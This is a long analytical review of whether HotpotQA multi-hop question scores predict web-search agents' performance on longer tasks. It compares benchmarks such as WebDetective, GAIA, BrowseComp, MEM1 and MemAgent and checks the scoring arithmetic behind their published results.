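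Under the repair model, GPT-5.5 did as well as if it had fixed 69% of its slips. Some of this comes from the grading, because a chain can pass even if the agent fails some of the intermediate checks that counted when it did the segments separately. *APIFlow-Bench* attributes the rest to genuine competence. Either way, raising a short-task score to the 20th power is not a reliable way to forecast performance on a chain 20 times as long.

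The model also doesn't account for agents that repeat themselves without making progress. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway through nearly half of its runs on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on simulated websites. Each action in such a run may look reasonable by itself. A second search with slightly different wording is often sensible, but a twentieth rarely is, and the agent has to remember the earlier searches to recognize the repetition. A two-hop question seldom gives an agent the chance to make this mistake, especially with a limit of four actions.

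### Measuring the task rather than the agent

Agents differ widely in how many searches they make on the same tasks. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) ran 16 models on 100 web search tasks with the same tools. The highest-scoring model, GPT-6.1-Sol, made the fewest searches, at 9.5 per task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the most, at 22, and scored 15 points lower. The older DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about the same as V4-Flash with 14 searches. A long run may therefore mean that the task is demanding or that the agent is wasting effort.

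This matters for the figures of 35 and 61 tool calls, which also come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, that model took 30.2 rounds of tool use per task, while GPT-6.1-Sol took 17.7. If the ratio were the same here, GPT-6.1-Sol would need about 21 calls on BrowseComp and 36 on LoHoSearch, which are still long searches by HotpotQA's standards. But at 21 steps, the agents with *p* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.99 would succeed 34% and 81% of the time, a smaller gap than at 35 steps.

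The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. On Odysseys, Opus 4.6 made more model calls than GPT-5.4 but took fewer actions, about 81 per task compared with 131. The value of *p* also depends on the unit. If an agent gets each action right with probability 0.99, a call with two actions succeeds with probability 0.98, so combining a success rate per action from one harness with a count of calls from another would be a mistake. Jang and colleagues also don't know the minimum number of steps each task requires, so they can't separate necessary steps from wasted ones.

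METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares an agent's success rate with the time people need for each task, which doesn't depend on the agent. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simple explanation of these results, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. This is the *p*ⁿ model with minutes instead of steps, and it doesn't require the steps to be equally long or hard.

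Ord's model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. METR found that it was only a sixth to a quarter. Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the chance of failure probably falls during a task, so agents do better on long tasks and worse on short ones than his first model implied.

Zhao shows that the data can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on half of its tasks and 90% on the other half. It completes 90% of two-step tasks, as would an agent that gets about 95% of steps right on every task. But it completes 36% of 35-step tasks, while the second agent would complete only 14%. The first agent's chance of failing a step doesn't change during a task, and nearly all of its long successes come from the easier half. The same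 problem affects any forecast based on an average HotpotQA score, even if the steps are independent.

Measuring horizon by how long a task takes a person has other drawbacks. Someone has to time people on every task, and a task that is slow for a person isn't always hard for an agent, which can read a long page in seconds. Human time also doesn't distinguish a long chain of dependent steps from a long list of independent lookups, such as the opening hours of thirty museums.

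The number of dependent decisions is closer to what critics of HotpotQA have in mind, but it is harder to count, and the number of hops is a poor substitute. In LoHoSearch's tree-shaped questions, only two layers of links separate the outermost clues from the answer, but the searches are long because many candidates fit each clue and the agent has to keep track of which ones it has ruled out. The number of decisions falls when an agent already knows one of the links.

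It is more practical to measure the effect of length directly, as Zhao and *APIFlow-Bench* do, by giving agents the same piece of work alone and as part of a longer task. On the Xbox errand, a researcher could test an agent on the fourth shop alone and again after it has searched the other three. If the agent did equally well both times, a large set of short errands would be just as informative and much cheaper to run. If one agent beat another in the first test but lost to it in the second, that would be evidence for the strong form of the complaint.

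## Does the question give away the route?

A HotpotQA question is short and usually spells out what to look up and in what order. If it asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects, an agent looks up the reserve, then the animal, then its old name. The agent never has to decide which facts about the reserve matter. In *Demystifying Deep Search*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that such questions test whether an agent can follow the steps it is given, not whether it can work them out itself. They built a benchmark, WebDetective, whose questions leave out the steps.

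### Three questions with one answer

Song and colleagues illustrate their argument with three questions whose answer is Graham Cornes, the father of the Australian footballer Kane Cornes. One is "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" This question contains a path hint, meaning it spells out the chain of links to follow. The agent looks up the brother (Chad), then Chad's stepmother (Nicole), then her husband.

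Another wording describes Graham Cornes, without naming him or his son, as a former footballer who presents on the radio station 5AA and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007. Song and colleagues call these details specification hints and associate them with BrowseComp. An agent can answer by collecting candidates and discarding those that fail a condition. *Question's Gambit* (2026) describes a search method that exploits such wording. The agent lists the question's constraints, and the software runs a separate search for each. The searches can run in parallel because the clues need not form a chain.

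The hint-free wording is "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" In WebDetective, the agent has to discover that the brother and the stepmother are worth looking up. It also has to infer that the stepmother's husband is Kane's father, which is likely but not certain, since half-brothers can have different fathers.

Song and colleagues wrote the path-hint example themselves rather than taking it from HotpotQA, but it fairly represents most bridge questions. It fits the rest of the dataset less well, because comparison questions have no chain to spell out, and questions whose answer must match several descriptions are closer to specification hints. MuSiQue has the same weakness as the bridge questions, since "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" still includes every link in the chain.

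### Turning one lookup into several

WebDetective's questions began as single-hop questions about Wikipedia. Each names one article and has another as its answer. The researchers removed the direct link between the two, and a program searched the remaining links for the shortest path. From each article on the path, it took the sentence that links to the next.

Many of these paths have nothing to do with the question. Two people may be connected through their universities, for example, which doesn't help establish who is whose father. The researchers therefore ran three checks on each question with a language model, Qwen3-235B. A question passed only if the model failed when it saw the question alone, succeeded when it also saw all the linking sentences, and failed whenever any one of those sentences was missing. Two reviewers then read about 450 of the questions that passed and kept 200,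 rejecting those with gaps in the logic or wording that hinted at the route.

Rewording the question isn't enough, because an agent could search for an unrelated page that mentions both Kane and Graham Cornes. Song and colleagues explain their solution most fully in the first version of the paper, from October 2025. They mask names throughout their copy of Wikipedia so that each name on the path appears only on the page before it. Chad's name is visible only on Kane's page, Nicole's only on Chad's and Graham's only on Nicole's, so the agent has to visit the pages in that order.

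Of the 200 questions, 55% have two hops, 31% have three and 14% have four or more. The paper's main text gives a range of two to four hops, but an appendix puts the longest at six.

A correct answer does not guarantee that the agent found the whole path, although the researchers claimed it did in the first version. For example, one question asks which compilation album includes the song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner". The intended path runs from a novel to a single and then to the album. But an agent could go from the novel to the band, Belle and Sebastian, and find the album in its discography, as the researchers acknowledge in the 2026 version. They now accept such routes if a second language model can answer the question from the pages the agent visited.

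As with other filters of this kind, a model that knows more than Qwen3 may not need every page.

### Scoring the evidence separately from the answer

Many benchmarks for search agents grade only the final answer. *AgentHop* criticises BrowseComp and others for this, because a wrong answer may come from poor searching or from poor use of what the search found. WebDetective scores the two skills separately.

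An agent has sufficient evidence for a question if it has every fact on the path. A fact counts if the agent visited the page that contains it. If the agent missed the page, the researchers test the model's memory with a prompt such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___?" and count the fact if the model fills the gap correctly. The score therefore measures memory as well as searching.

Two F1 scores then grade what the agent did. In both, *P* is precision and *R* is recall, as in HotpotQA's F1.

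- **Knowledge Utilisation**: *R* is the share of questions with sufficient evidence that the agent answered correctly. *P* is the share of all its attempted answers that were correct and had sufficient evidence.
- **Good Refusal**: *R* is the share of questions without sufficient evidence that the agent declined to answer. *P* is the share of its refusals that were on such questions.

OpenAI's o3-Pro, for example, had sufficient evidence on 142 of the 200 questions (71%). The remaining counts are the only whole numbers that fit its published scores. It attempted 194 questions, refused 6, and correctly answered 83 of the 142. So *R* = 83/142 and *P* = 83/194, which gives a Knowledge Utilisation F1 of 49.40%. It refused 3 of the 58 questions without sufficient evidence, so *R* = 3/58 and *P* = 3/6, which gives a Good Refusal F1 of 9.37%.

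The Generation Score averages the two and multiplies the result by the share of questions with sufficient evidence:

(9.37 + 49.40) / 2 × 0.71 = 20.86.

The multiplication prevents an agent from getting a high score by barely searching and refusing nearly everything.

The same counts show a problem with the refusal score. o3-Pro gave 112 correct answers in all, so 29 of them were to questions on which it supposedly lacked the evidence. That is half of the 58. Some may have been good guesses, and for others the model may have known the answer or found a route that the researchers didn't recognise. But the refusal score treats all 29 as questions o3-Pro should have declined to answer. A separate Search Score gives credit for 14 of them, because the agent searched and took no more hops than the intended path.

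The Generation Score can also be a poor guide to which agent is more useful. Doubao-1.6-Flash, a ByteDance model, answered 13.5% of questions correctly, compared with 56.0% for o3-Pro. Yet Doubao's Generation Score was 20.00, almost the same as o3-Pro's, because it was much better at refusing. An agent that found all the evidence and answered every question correctly would have nothing to refuse, so its Good Refusal F1 would be undefined.

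### What the models of 2025 got wrong

Song and colleagues tested 25 models in a loop like ReAct's, with at most 40 tool calls and a context window of 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 words). The table shows the five models with the highest Pass@1, the share of questions solved on a single attempt. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Sufficient evidence | Pass@1 | Generation Score | Forget | Lead-astray |
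|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0 | 56.0 | 20.9 | 22 | 25 |
| o3 | 70.0 | 53.5 | 18.3 | 24 | 24 |
| GPT-5 | 79.0 | 50.5 | 23.2 | 18 | 33 |
| Grok-4 | 74.0 | 50.5 | 34.7 | 24 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0 | 44.5 | 28.5 | 27 | 31 |

With 200 questions, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 7 points, so the order of the top four is uncertain.

These results are old, and current models may do much better. Song and colleagues still gave 56.0% as the best score in their slides for the 2026 conference, and the project's code page, Alibaba-NLP's *WebDetective*, has no leaderboard. Newer scores might not be strictly comparable, because the released software defaults to reading live Wikipedia, whose text and links change.

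GPT-5 had sufficient evidence on 79% of questions but answered only 50.5% correctly. The difference understates how often it failed despite having sufficient evidence, because some of its correct answers came without it. Its scores imply that it correctly answered 88 of the 158 questions for which it had sufficient evidence, or 56%.

The Forget and Lead-astray tests are meant to explain such failures. The researchers give the model the question again with only the relevant passages it found. If it still fails, they count the case as Forget, because the model could supply each missing fact when asked directly but didn't use those facts to answer the full question. If it now succeeds, they count the case as Lead-astray, because irrelevant pages and failed searches had apparently misled it.

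Averaged over 25 models, the Forget rate was about 10 points higher than the Lead-astray rate. Song and colleagues conclude that failing to use available evidence is a bigger problem than distraction, but this doesn't hold for the best models. The Lead-astray rate was higher for four of the five in the table, and the two rates were equal for o3. The average gap comes from weaker models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, which had a Forget rate of 100% and a Lead-astray rate of zero.

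The published formulas divide both rates by the number of failures, so they should sum to 100%, but GPT-5's sum to only 51%. Its rates correspond exactly to 28 and 52 of its 158 questions with sufficient evidence, so the researchers probably divided by all 158 rather than by the number of failures. If so, GPT-5 could answer 130 of the 158 (82%) from the relevant passages and its own memory, compared with 56% at the end of a real search.

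Without a path hint, GPT-5 could usually work out how the relevant passages fitted together once the irrelevant text was removed. It seems to have had more trouble picking out the right facts from everything it had read. A path hint would probably help with that too, since an agent that knows it is looking for someone's stepmother can ignore football statistics.

Song and colleagues also describe failures in the runs. Some agents learned that Chad was Kane's brother, then declared the search hopeless without opening Chad's page. Others searched again for people they had already found, which is more a failure of memory than of route-finding. The researchers' harness, EvidenceLoop, stores each retrieved fact with its source, runs several agents in parallel and checks proposed answers against the stored text. It raised the Pass@1 of one version of DeepSeek-R1 from 20.5% to 28.5%. Without the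 store of facts, EvidenceLoop's Search Score fell from 71.5% to 63.0%.

### A hard route can be short

WebDetective's questions are difficult, but their paths are hardly longer than HotpotQA's, and only 14% have more than three hops. Giving Claude Opus 4.1 a context window of 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000 barely changed its scores, which suggests that it seldom needed to keep much text in context. An agent that does well on WebDetective has shown that it can find a short route, but it could still go off course over the 60 or 80 steps of a longer task.

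A task can also be hard when there is no route to find. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, the models still went wrong as the task grew longer. Finding a route and following a long one are therefore separate difficulties, and a benchmark can test either without the other. Finding the cheapest Xbox involves some of both, because the agent knows which shops to compare but not how to search each one.

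Without directions, a search can still be long when the path is short. Suppose that every page has five links that look worth following. With a path hint, an agent opens one page per hop. Without one, an agent that tried every promising link would open up to 1 + 5 = 6 pages for two hops, 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 for three and 156 for four, which is far beyond WebDetective's limit of 40 tool calls. Good judgement reduces these numbers, since a question about someone's father makes links to family members more promising than links to football clubs. WebDetective's software records how many tool calls each model makes, which would show how much searching the missing hints cause, but the main results table omits those counts.

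### Masked pages and real requests

The question about Kane Cornes's father would take one lookup on the real Wikipedia. It takes three in WebDetective, which hides the obvious answer, and this may cause some of the failures. If an article about a well-known footballer doesn't name his father, and a search for the father finds nothing, a sensible person might conclude that Wikipedia doesn't have the answer. Song and colleagues note that agents can't tell a masked fact from one they haven't looked for yet. Giving up at that point is wrong in WebDetective but might be reasonable elsewhere.

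The masking helps researchers tell whether an agent worked out a connection or came across the answer by luck, which is hard to tell on the open web. People also sometimes need a fact that no page states directly and have to piece it together from several. WebDetective tests this ability under controlled conditions, but it can't show how often a web agent would need it.

Song and colleagues say that real questions rarely contain the help found in hinted questions, but they present no data on what people ask. They are probably right about path hints like the one in the Kane Cornes question, since few people who know they want the husband of the brother's stepmother would need to phrase it that way.

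Specification hints are different because real users may supply them. Someone who has forgotten a film's title will describe its plot and actors, and someone shopping for a console will give the colour and storage. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InteractComp*, cite research on such "tip-of-the-tongue" searches, but also point to collections of real queries in which people often leave out details that the agent needs. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) similarly criticises existing search benchmarks for assuming that queries are complete. A hint-free question that still has exactly one answer is only one of several kinds of request an agent will get.

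### The comparison that is missing

Song and colleagues' central claim is that current agents are good at following a route but bad at discovering one. To test this, they would need to give the same agents the same questions with and without hints, which they don't do. They show that agents do badly on hint-free questions, but the masking, the small context window or the difficulty of combining facts could also have lowered the scores. Comparing the results with HotpotQA scores from other studies wouldn't test the claim either, because the questions, tools and grading all differ.

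The experiment would be fairly easy to run because each WebDetective question already comes with a path. Researchers could write a version of each question that states the path and test it in the same masked Wikipedia with the same limits. If o3-Pro's score rose from 56% to 90%, most of its original failures would have come from not finding the route, whereas a rise to only 60% would mean other causes mattered more.

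*InteractComp* does compare the same questions with and without some of their details. Each of its 210 questions describes a little-known target using only features it shares with something more famous. The best score was 71.5% when models were also given the distinguishing details, but 13.7% when they had to get them by asking a simulated user yes-or-no questions. Song and colleagues have a different effect in mind, though. Without the details, an *InteractComp* question has several plausible answers, and the agent's main mistake is to pick one without asking. Making agents ask questions before answering raised accuracy from about 14% to 40%.

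Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* They had eight models make decisions on simulated websites, where the obvious choice was often wrong. For example, a refund request might look fraudulent until the agent checks the customer's order history. Each task had an open-ended version and one with a hint about where to look, such as "by checking the referenced user's actual comments". Agents could take up to 25 steps.

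The hints raised the average share of evidence pages that agents visited by 16.0 percentage points on shopping tasks, 9.0 on Reddit moderation and 3.2 on reviews of Wikipedia edits. Decision accuracy rose by 11.4 points on shopping and 7.9 on Reddit, but did not rise on Wikipedia. Sakib and colleagues suggest that the evidence on Wikipedia tasks often contradicts a convincing first impression, so an agent can find it and still keep its initial judgment.

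These results support the idea that hints reduce the work left to an agent, but they probably overstate the effect, because the researchers tried two kinds of hinted prompt and reported the better result for each model and type of task. The tasks also require a judgement about a case rather than a fact found by following a chain of steps.

The experiments also offer some evidence on whether hints could change which agent looks best. The strong form of the complaint about HotpotQA requires that they do. Without hints, Qwen3-32B made the fewest correct decisions of the eight models on shopping tasks, at 32.0%. With hints it reached 57.2%, higher than any of the eight had scored without them, and its gain was more than twice the average. On Wikipedia tasks, the same model did 13 points worse with hints. The experiments used only 115 tasks across the three sites, so differences for a single model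 are uncertain. But if hints do help some models much more than others, a benchmark full of them could favour the wrong agent for work that comes without hints.

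## Do HotpotQA scores carry over to longer tasks?

Testing the strong form of the complaint requires running the same agents on HotpotQA and on longer tasks, and few studies have done this. The best evidence comes from *Beyond Ten Turns* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a search agent called ASearcher and tests several older systems with the same search engine and web browser.

### Close on HotpotQA, far apart on GAIA

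Four of the older systems have scores on both short and long tests. One is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, used without tools. Search-o1 prompts the same model to search as it reasons, and SimpleDeepSearcher trains it on examples of web searches. Search-R1-32B is a larger version of the agent that Jin and colleagues trained on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

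The table gives their scores in percent. Frames questions draw on several documents, and professionals wrote the search questions in xbench-DeepSearch. In every column except F1, a language model judged whether each answer was correct.

| System | HotpotQA (F1) | HotpotQA (judged) | Frames | GAIA | xbench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, no tools | 39.1 | 42.1 | 29.9 | 23.1 | 11.8 |
| Search-R1-32B | 60.3 | 64.2 | 44.1 | 28.6 | 19.5 |
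| Search-o1 | 58.4 | 65.3 | 63.6 | 48.1 | 40.3 |
| SimpleDeepSearcher | 62.0 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 47.6 | 35.8 |

All four systems scored lower on GAIA and xbench than on HotpotQA, but the relative drop varied. Search-R1's GAIA score was 45% of its judged HotpotQA score, while Search-o1's was 74%.

When the model judge marks the HotpotQA answers, the four systems rank in the same order as on Frames. The order on GAIA and xbench differs only in that Search-o1 and SimpleDeepSearcher swap places, and on GAIA they are just half a point apart. HotpotQA F1 scores match the longer tasks less well, because they put Search-R1 ahead of Search-o1, which scores about 20 points higher on both GAIA and xbench. Jin and colleagues rewarded Search-R1 for answers that exactly matched the reference, so it probably learned to phrase answers in a way that raises its F1 score.

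Even the judged score barely distinguishes the three agents that search. Search-R1 and Search-o1 are 1.1 points apart, well within the margin of error for the 1,000 questions that Gao and colleagues sampled. The 19.5-point gap between the same two agents on GAIA is unlikely to be due to chance, even though that test had only 103 questions. A developer relying on the judged HotpotQA score would have seen little reason to choose one over the other.

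Search-R1, Search-o1 and ASearcher handled one GAIA question differently. The agent has to identify a bacterium from a genus named after Copenhagen, find a 2021 study through the bacterium's Wikipedia page, look up papers by two other people, and work out which animal the study and papers have in common. Search-R1 put several of the unknowns into a single query and drew conclusions that its search results didn't support. Search-o1 found the right articles but overlooked a key detail. ASearcher listed the candidate animals, settled on mice, and used further turns to check its answer.

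### Catching up on one test only

Search-R1's weakness on GAIA may have more to do with its underlying model than with its training. Jin and colleagues built Search-R1 on Qwen2.5 models, which don't reason at length the way QwQ does. In *WebSailor*, Li, Zhang and Yin (2025) ran the Search-o1 method with two models of the same size. It scored 39.8% on GAIA and 25.0% on xbench with QwQ-32B, but only 28.2% and 3.7% with Qwen2.5-32B. These differences of about 12 points on GAIA and 21 on xbench are enough to explain more than half of Search-R1's deficit on GAIA and all of its deficit on xbench.

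Training on HotpotQA questions seems to have hidden this difference on HotpotQA itself. Jin and colleagues found that a 7B Qwen2.5 model answered 18.7% of HotpotQA questions exactly right when prompted to search, and 37.0% after Search-R1 training. Some of that gain is probably unrelated to searching, because training the model on the same questions without a search tool raised its score from 18.3% to 23.7%.

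Gains from training on HotpotQA don't always carry over, even to other short questions. One 3B version of Search-R1 scored 28.4% on HotpotQA, compared with 22.1% for a prompted model of the same size. On Bamboogle, another set of two-hop questions, it scored 8.8% and the prompted model scored 32.0%. HotpotQA scores are hardest to interpret when only some of the agents have trained on HotpotQA.

ASearcher can't provide another comparison because Gao and colleagues don't report both HotpotQA and GAIA scores for any one version. The 14B version, trained with a local copy of Wikipedia, scored 70.5% on HotpotQA with web tools, higher than any 32B system in the table, but they ran only the 32B version on GAIA.

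### Comparisons within and between studies

Li and colleagues also compare two strong models on short and long questions, using the same browsing tools. The short questions came from the training set of WebDancer, an earlier agent, and more than half of the successful runs on them took only two tool calls. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 90.2% of these and DeepSeek-R1 solved 84.4%. On the long questions, which came from BrowseComp, o4-mini solved 26.3% and DeepSeek-R1 solved 9.5%. o4-mini therefore led on both sets, by about 6 points on the short questions and 17 on the long ones.

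The simple model of length, in which mistakes are independent, fits these figures well. If answering a BrowseComp question were equivalent to answering 13 of the easier questions correctly in a row, the expected scores would be 0.902¹³ = 26% and 0.844¹³ = 11%. The exponent was chosen to fit o4-mini's score, so only DeepSeek-R1's score tests the model, and one match could be luck. Still, the results are consistent with a short test that ranks agents correctly but understates the differences between them.

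Scores from separate studies depend too much on the set-up to be combined, even though combining them would give more pairs. Gao et al. and Li et al. both ran Search-o1 with QwQ-32B on the same 103-question subset of GAIA, but one team got 48.1% and the other 39.8%. On xbench they got 40.3% and 25.0%. When QwQ answered without tools, the two teams' scores differed by only about one point on each test, so the larger gaps probably come from the search tools or the harness rather than the grading.

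A gap of 8 or 15 points is larger than many of the differences between agents that a correlation would depend on. Different step limits also make scores harder to compare. Li and colleagues allowed 30 tool calls, while *LongSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) allowed 300. LongSeeker, a 30B agent, solved 61.5% of a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, compared with 10.5% on BrowseComp for the 32B version of WebSailor. The agents also differ in their base model, training and context management, so we can't tell from the scores how much the extra calls helped.

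Newer studies have mostly stopped using HotpotQA, so they provide little evidence on whether its scores carry over to longer tasks. Lu and colleagues tested LongSeeker on English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp, xbench and GAIA. *LexiHorizon* (2026) has the right design, comparing agents under the same search engine, tools, step budget and grader, but all three of its tests are long-search benchmarks.

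### Training on harder questions

Gao and colleagues thought most HotpotQA questions were too easy to train good long-horizon agents, which suggests that the questions don't exercise most of the skills needed for long searches. To select harder ones, they trained a model on 304,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and had it answer each one 16 times. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly at least once but less than half the time, and needed more than one search turn. This left about 16,000 questions, or 5%.

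They then used a language model to make other questions harder. In "When was Michael P. Hein born?", for example, the model replaced his name with facts about him, including that he was County Executive of Ulster County, New York, and had allowed the Catskill Mountain Railroad to keep operating. It then replaced the railroad's name with the vaguer "a historic mountain railway". The researchers removed questions that QwQ could answer without tools, which left 25,624.

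Reinforcement learning raised the 32B agent's score from 43.7% to 58.7% on GAIA and from 28.7% to 51.1% on xbench. The final stage of training used only questions that needed at least five tool calls, and it accounted for 5.9 points of the GAIA gain and 9.0 points of the xbench gain. This suggests that harder questions help, though the extra training may also explain the improvement. ASearcher could also take up to 128 turns during training, compared with four for Search-R1, and Gao and colleagues didn't test the longer limit and the harder questions separately.

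Li and colleagues trained WebSailor only on hard questions. They argue that two-hop questions have a clear path to the answer and usually take one or two rounds of searching, so an agent trained on them never learns to explore. They built networks of facts by following random links between web pages, wrote questions about parts of each network, and made the clues vague. They kept only example runs with more than five tool calls. The 32B WebSailor scored 10.5% on BrowseComp and 53.2% on GAIA, compared with 2.5% and 40.7% for the 32B WebDancer.

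WebSailor also did better than the other agents on 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, so training on hard searches doesn't seem to hurt performance on easy ones. Search-R1's training on easy questions, however, helped it only a little on GAIA. But Li and colleagues changed more than the questions, including how they prepared the example runs and which reinforcement learning method they used. Harder questions are also harder to check. One of their two published examples asks for a piece of music associated with a South American capital, but the answer given is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris.

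### Joining short questions and burying them in text

Some researchers have tried to turn HotpotQA into a long task. *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) combines several questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions into one prompt and requires an answer to each. At every turn, the agent summarizes what it knows and what remains to be done. The software then deletes the older summaries and search results, so the context stays about the same length.

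The MEM1 paper trained a 7B model on pairs of questions and tested it on up to 16 at a time. With 16 questions, the model performed 3.5 times as well as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is twice its size, and used 3.7 times less memory. An agent can therefore learn from short tasks how to manage its memory over much longer ones.

Sixteen two-hop questions may require 32 searches, but the longest chain of dependent searches is still two. A mistake on one question doesn't affect the others. The agent mainly needs to store its answers and keep track of which questions are left.

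If an agent answers 80% of single questions correctly and joining questions into one task does no harm, it will get about 13 of 16 joined questions right. Any lower score must come from forgetting, confusion or running out of steps. In a chain where each answer leads to the next question, the same agent would reach the end only about 3% of the time (0.8¹⁶), even with a perfect memory.

Joined questions do involve some planning, because the agent must decide which question to work on and when to give up on it. Zhou and colleagues report that MEM1 learned to break up complex queries, verify earlier answers and change its query when a search failed. An agent can apply these skills to each question separately, whereas on the Xbox errand a low price in the first shop affects which offers are worth opening in the fourth.

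Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) lengthened the text in *MemAgent* by hiding the paragraphs needed for a HotpotQA question in documents of 7,000 to 3.5 million tokens. Their agent reads 5,000 tokens at a time and keeps a memory of 1,024 tokens, which it rewrites after each piece, or about 700 times in the longest documents.

The 14B version of MemAgent got 80.5% of the questions right at 7,000 tokens and 71.1% at 3.5 million. A version of Qwen2.5-14B with a million-token context window, which read everything at once, fell from 60.2% at 7,000 tokens to zero at 896,000. The scores appear to come from only 128 questions at each length, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the contrast between the two models is far too large for that.

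This is a hard test of memory, but it doesn't test search. The text arrives in a fixed order, and the agent chooses only what to write down. The main difficulty is that evidence may come in the wrong order. On the question about the Congolese nature reserve, for instance, the paragraph about bonobos may come before the one about the reserve, so the agent has to decide whether to save the animal's former name before it knows which animal the question means. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) addresses this problem by letting the agent return to earlier memories, and tests this method on HotpotQA questions padded with up to 6,400 documents.

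Memory that works on padded text may work less well on websites. *AMBER* (Savadikar, Zhang et al., 2026) compared a memory that the agent rewrites at each step, as in MEM1 and MemAgent, with one it can only add to. On simulated websites, agents that rewrote their memory deleted facts they still needed and feedback about failed actions, then repeated the mistakes. The add-only memory raised the average success rate by 4.1 points, though rewriting worked equally well with much more expensive training examples. MemAgent's test couldn't have revealed the problem with feedback, because an agent reading a fixed document has no failed actions to remember.

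### Rejecting questions that are only joined

*GTA* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) takes the opposite approach to MEM1. Its program collects pages from a website, pairs related ones, and has a language model write a question that requires both pages. A filter then rejects any question that merely joins two independent lookups, for example with "and", so it would reject MEM1's questions, which are deliberately built that way.

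The resulting tasks are harder to answer with a single search. A model that answered from the snippets of a Google search got 14% of GTA's tasks right, compared with 95% and 100% on AgentTrek and NNetNav, two earlier sets of web tasks. (For those two sets, the researchers included only tasks that asked for information.)

GTA's published examples are less demanding than you would expect from the filter. In one, the agent must find which of two baseball players has more career strikeouts, the same kind of comparison that HotpotQA's workers wrote in 2018. In another, the agent must find the maximum dose of a sleeping aid and whether the aid is safe to take with a second drug. The agent can read the warning about the second drug without knowing the dose.

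The definition of a hop is part of the weakness. Huang and colleagues say that a task has *n* hops if the answer requires evidence from at least *n* pages, whether or not the agent must read one page to know which to open next. Since the program starts from pairs of pages, most of the tasks probably need evidence from just two, although reaching them may take many clicks. People who reviewed 20 tasks from each of three datasets rated GTA's the most complex but the least realistic.

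### HotpotQA as a test of one skill

HotpotQA has practical advantages that longer tests lack. Each question takes only a few searches, a short script can score the answers, and the collection of articles can stay fixed. The full set of 7,405 development questions gives a margin of error of about one point, compared with about ten for the 103 GAIA questions. The score is also fairly stable across search tools. In tests by Gao and colleagues, Search-R1-32B scored 64.0% with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and 64.2% with the live web.

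These advantages allow experiments that would be very expensive on longer tasks. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) studied whether a document that is useful by itself is also useful to an agent in the middle of a search. They ran an agent on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, with at most four searches each. For every document the agent read, they returned to that point in the search, deleted the document and reran the rest. This gave 23,322 comparisons.

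One question asks for the party of Hawaii's sixth governor, who passed bills on global warming. The agent first found a passage that identified the governor as Linda Lingle but didn't mention her party. The passage was still essential, because the agent found the party by using her name in its next search.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured a document's immediate usefulness by how much it improved the answer of a model that read nothing else. They measured its value to the search by deleting it and checking whether the final answer got worse, the next query found less of the evidence, or the agent needed more turns. The two measures were practically uncorrelated (−0.026). About 36% of the documents helped the search without helping the model that read only that document.

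This evidence is weaker than it looks. Only 3.3% of the documents helped the isolated reader at all, so that measure varied too little to correlate much with anything. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that the 36% is almost exactly what we would expect if the two measures were unrelated. Standard search scores vary much more, but ranking the documents by them also gave a correlation near zero.

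The measure of a document's value to the search may also be noisy. On average, deleting a document slightly improved the final answer. A small model such as the 7B one in this study can easily search differently after any change to what it reads, and some of those searches will be better by luck. This randomness would push the correlation towards zero even if useful documents helped the search.

The study's evidence on search terms is more convincing. Names and topics that helped to distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for those found only in irrelevant documents. The agent was picking out useful leads as it read. An agent on a 60-step search also needs to do this. HotpotQA's bridge questions are an easy way to test this skill, but they can't show whether the agent would remember a lead 40 steps later or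 know when to abandon it.

### A shared skill or general ability?

HotpotQA scores could predict performance on long tasks even if those tasks shared no search skills with HotpotQA, because more capable models tend to do better on most tests, including many unrelated to the web. Across a wide enough range of models, HotpotQA would probably correlate with BrowseComp for this reason alone. That correlation would be enough to rank models roughly, but it wouldn't help a developer choose between two agents built on equally capable models.

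To separate the two explanations, researchers could test many agents on HotpotQA (*H*), on a long web benchmark (*L*) and on a reasoning test that involves no searching (*G*). They could then estimate

*L* = *a* + *bG* + *cH*.

If *c* were close to zero, HotpotQA would add nothing to the reasoning test's results. If *c* were clearly positive, HotpotQA would measure something else that long tasks require, such as skill at searching. The agents would all need the same tools and step limits, and researchers would have to analyse those trained on HotpotQA separately.

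Another approach is to hold the model fixed and change only how it searches. In a crude example from Gao and colleagues, giving QwQ-32B the Search-o1 tools raised its judged score from 42.1% to 65.3% on HotpotQA and from 23.1% to 48.1% on GAIA. The model's general ability was the same with and without the tools, so the gains on both tests came from access to search. It would be more useful to know whether smaller improvements in searching also raise both scores.

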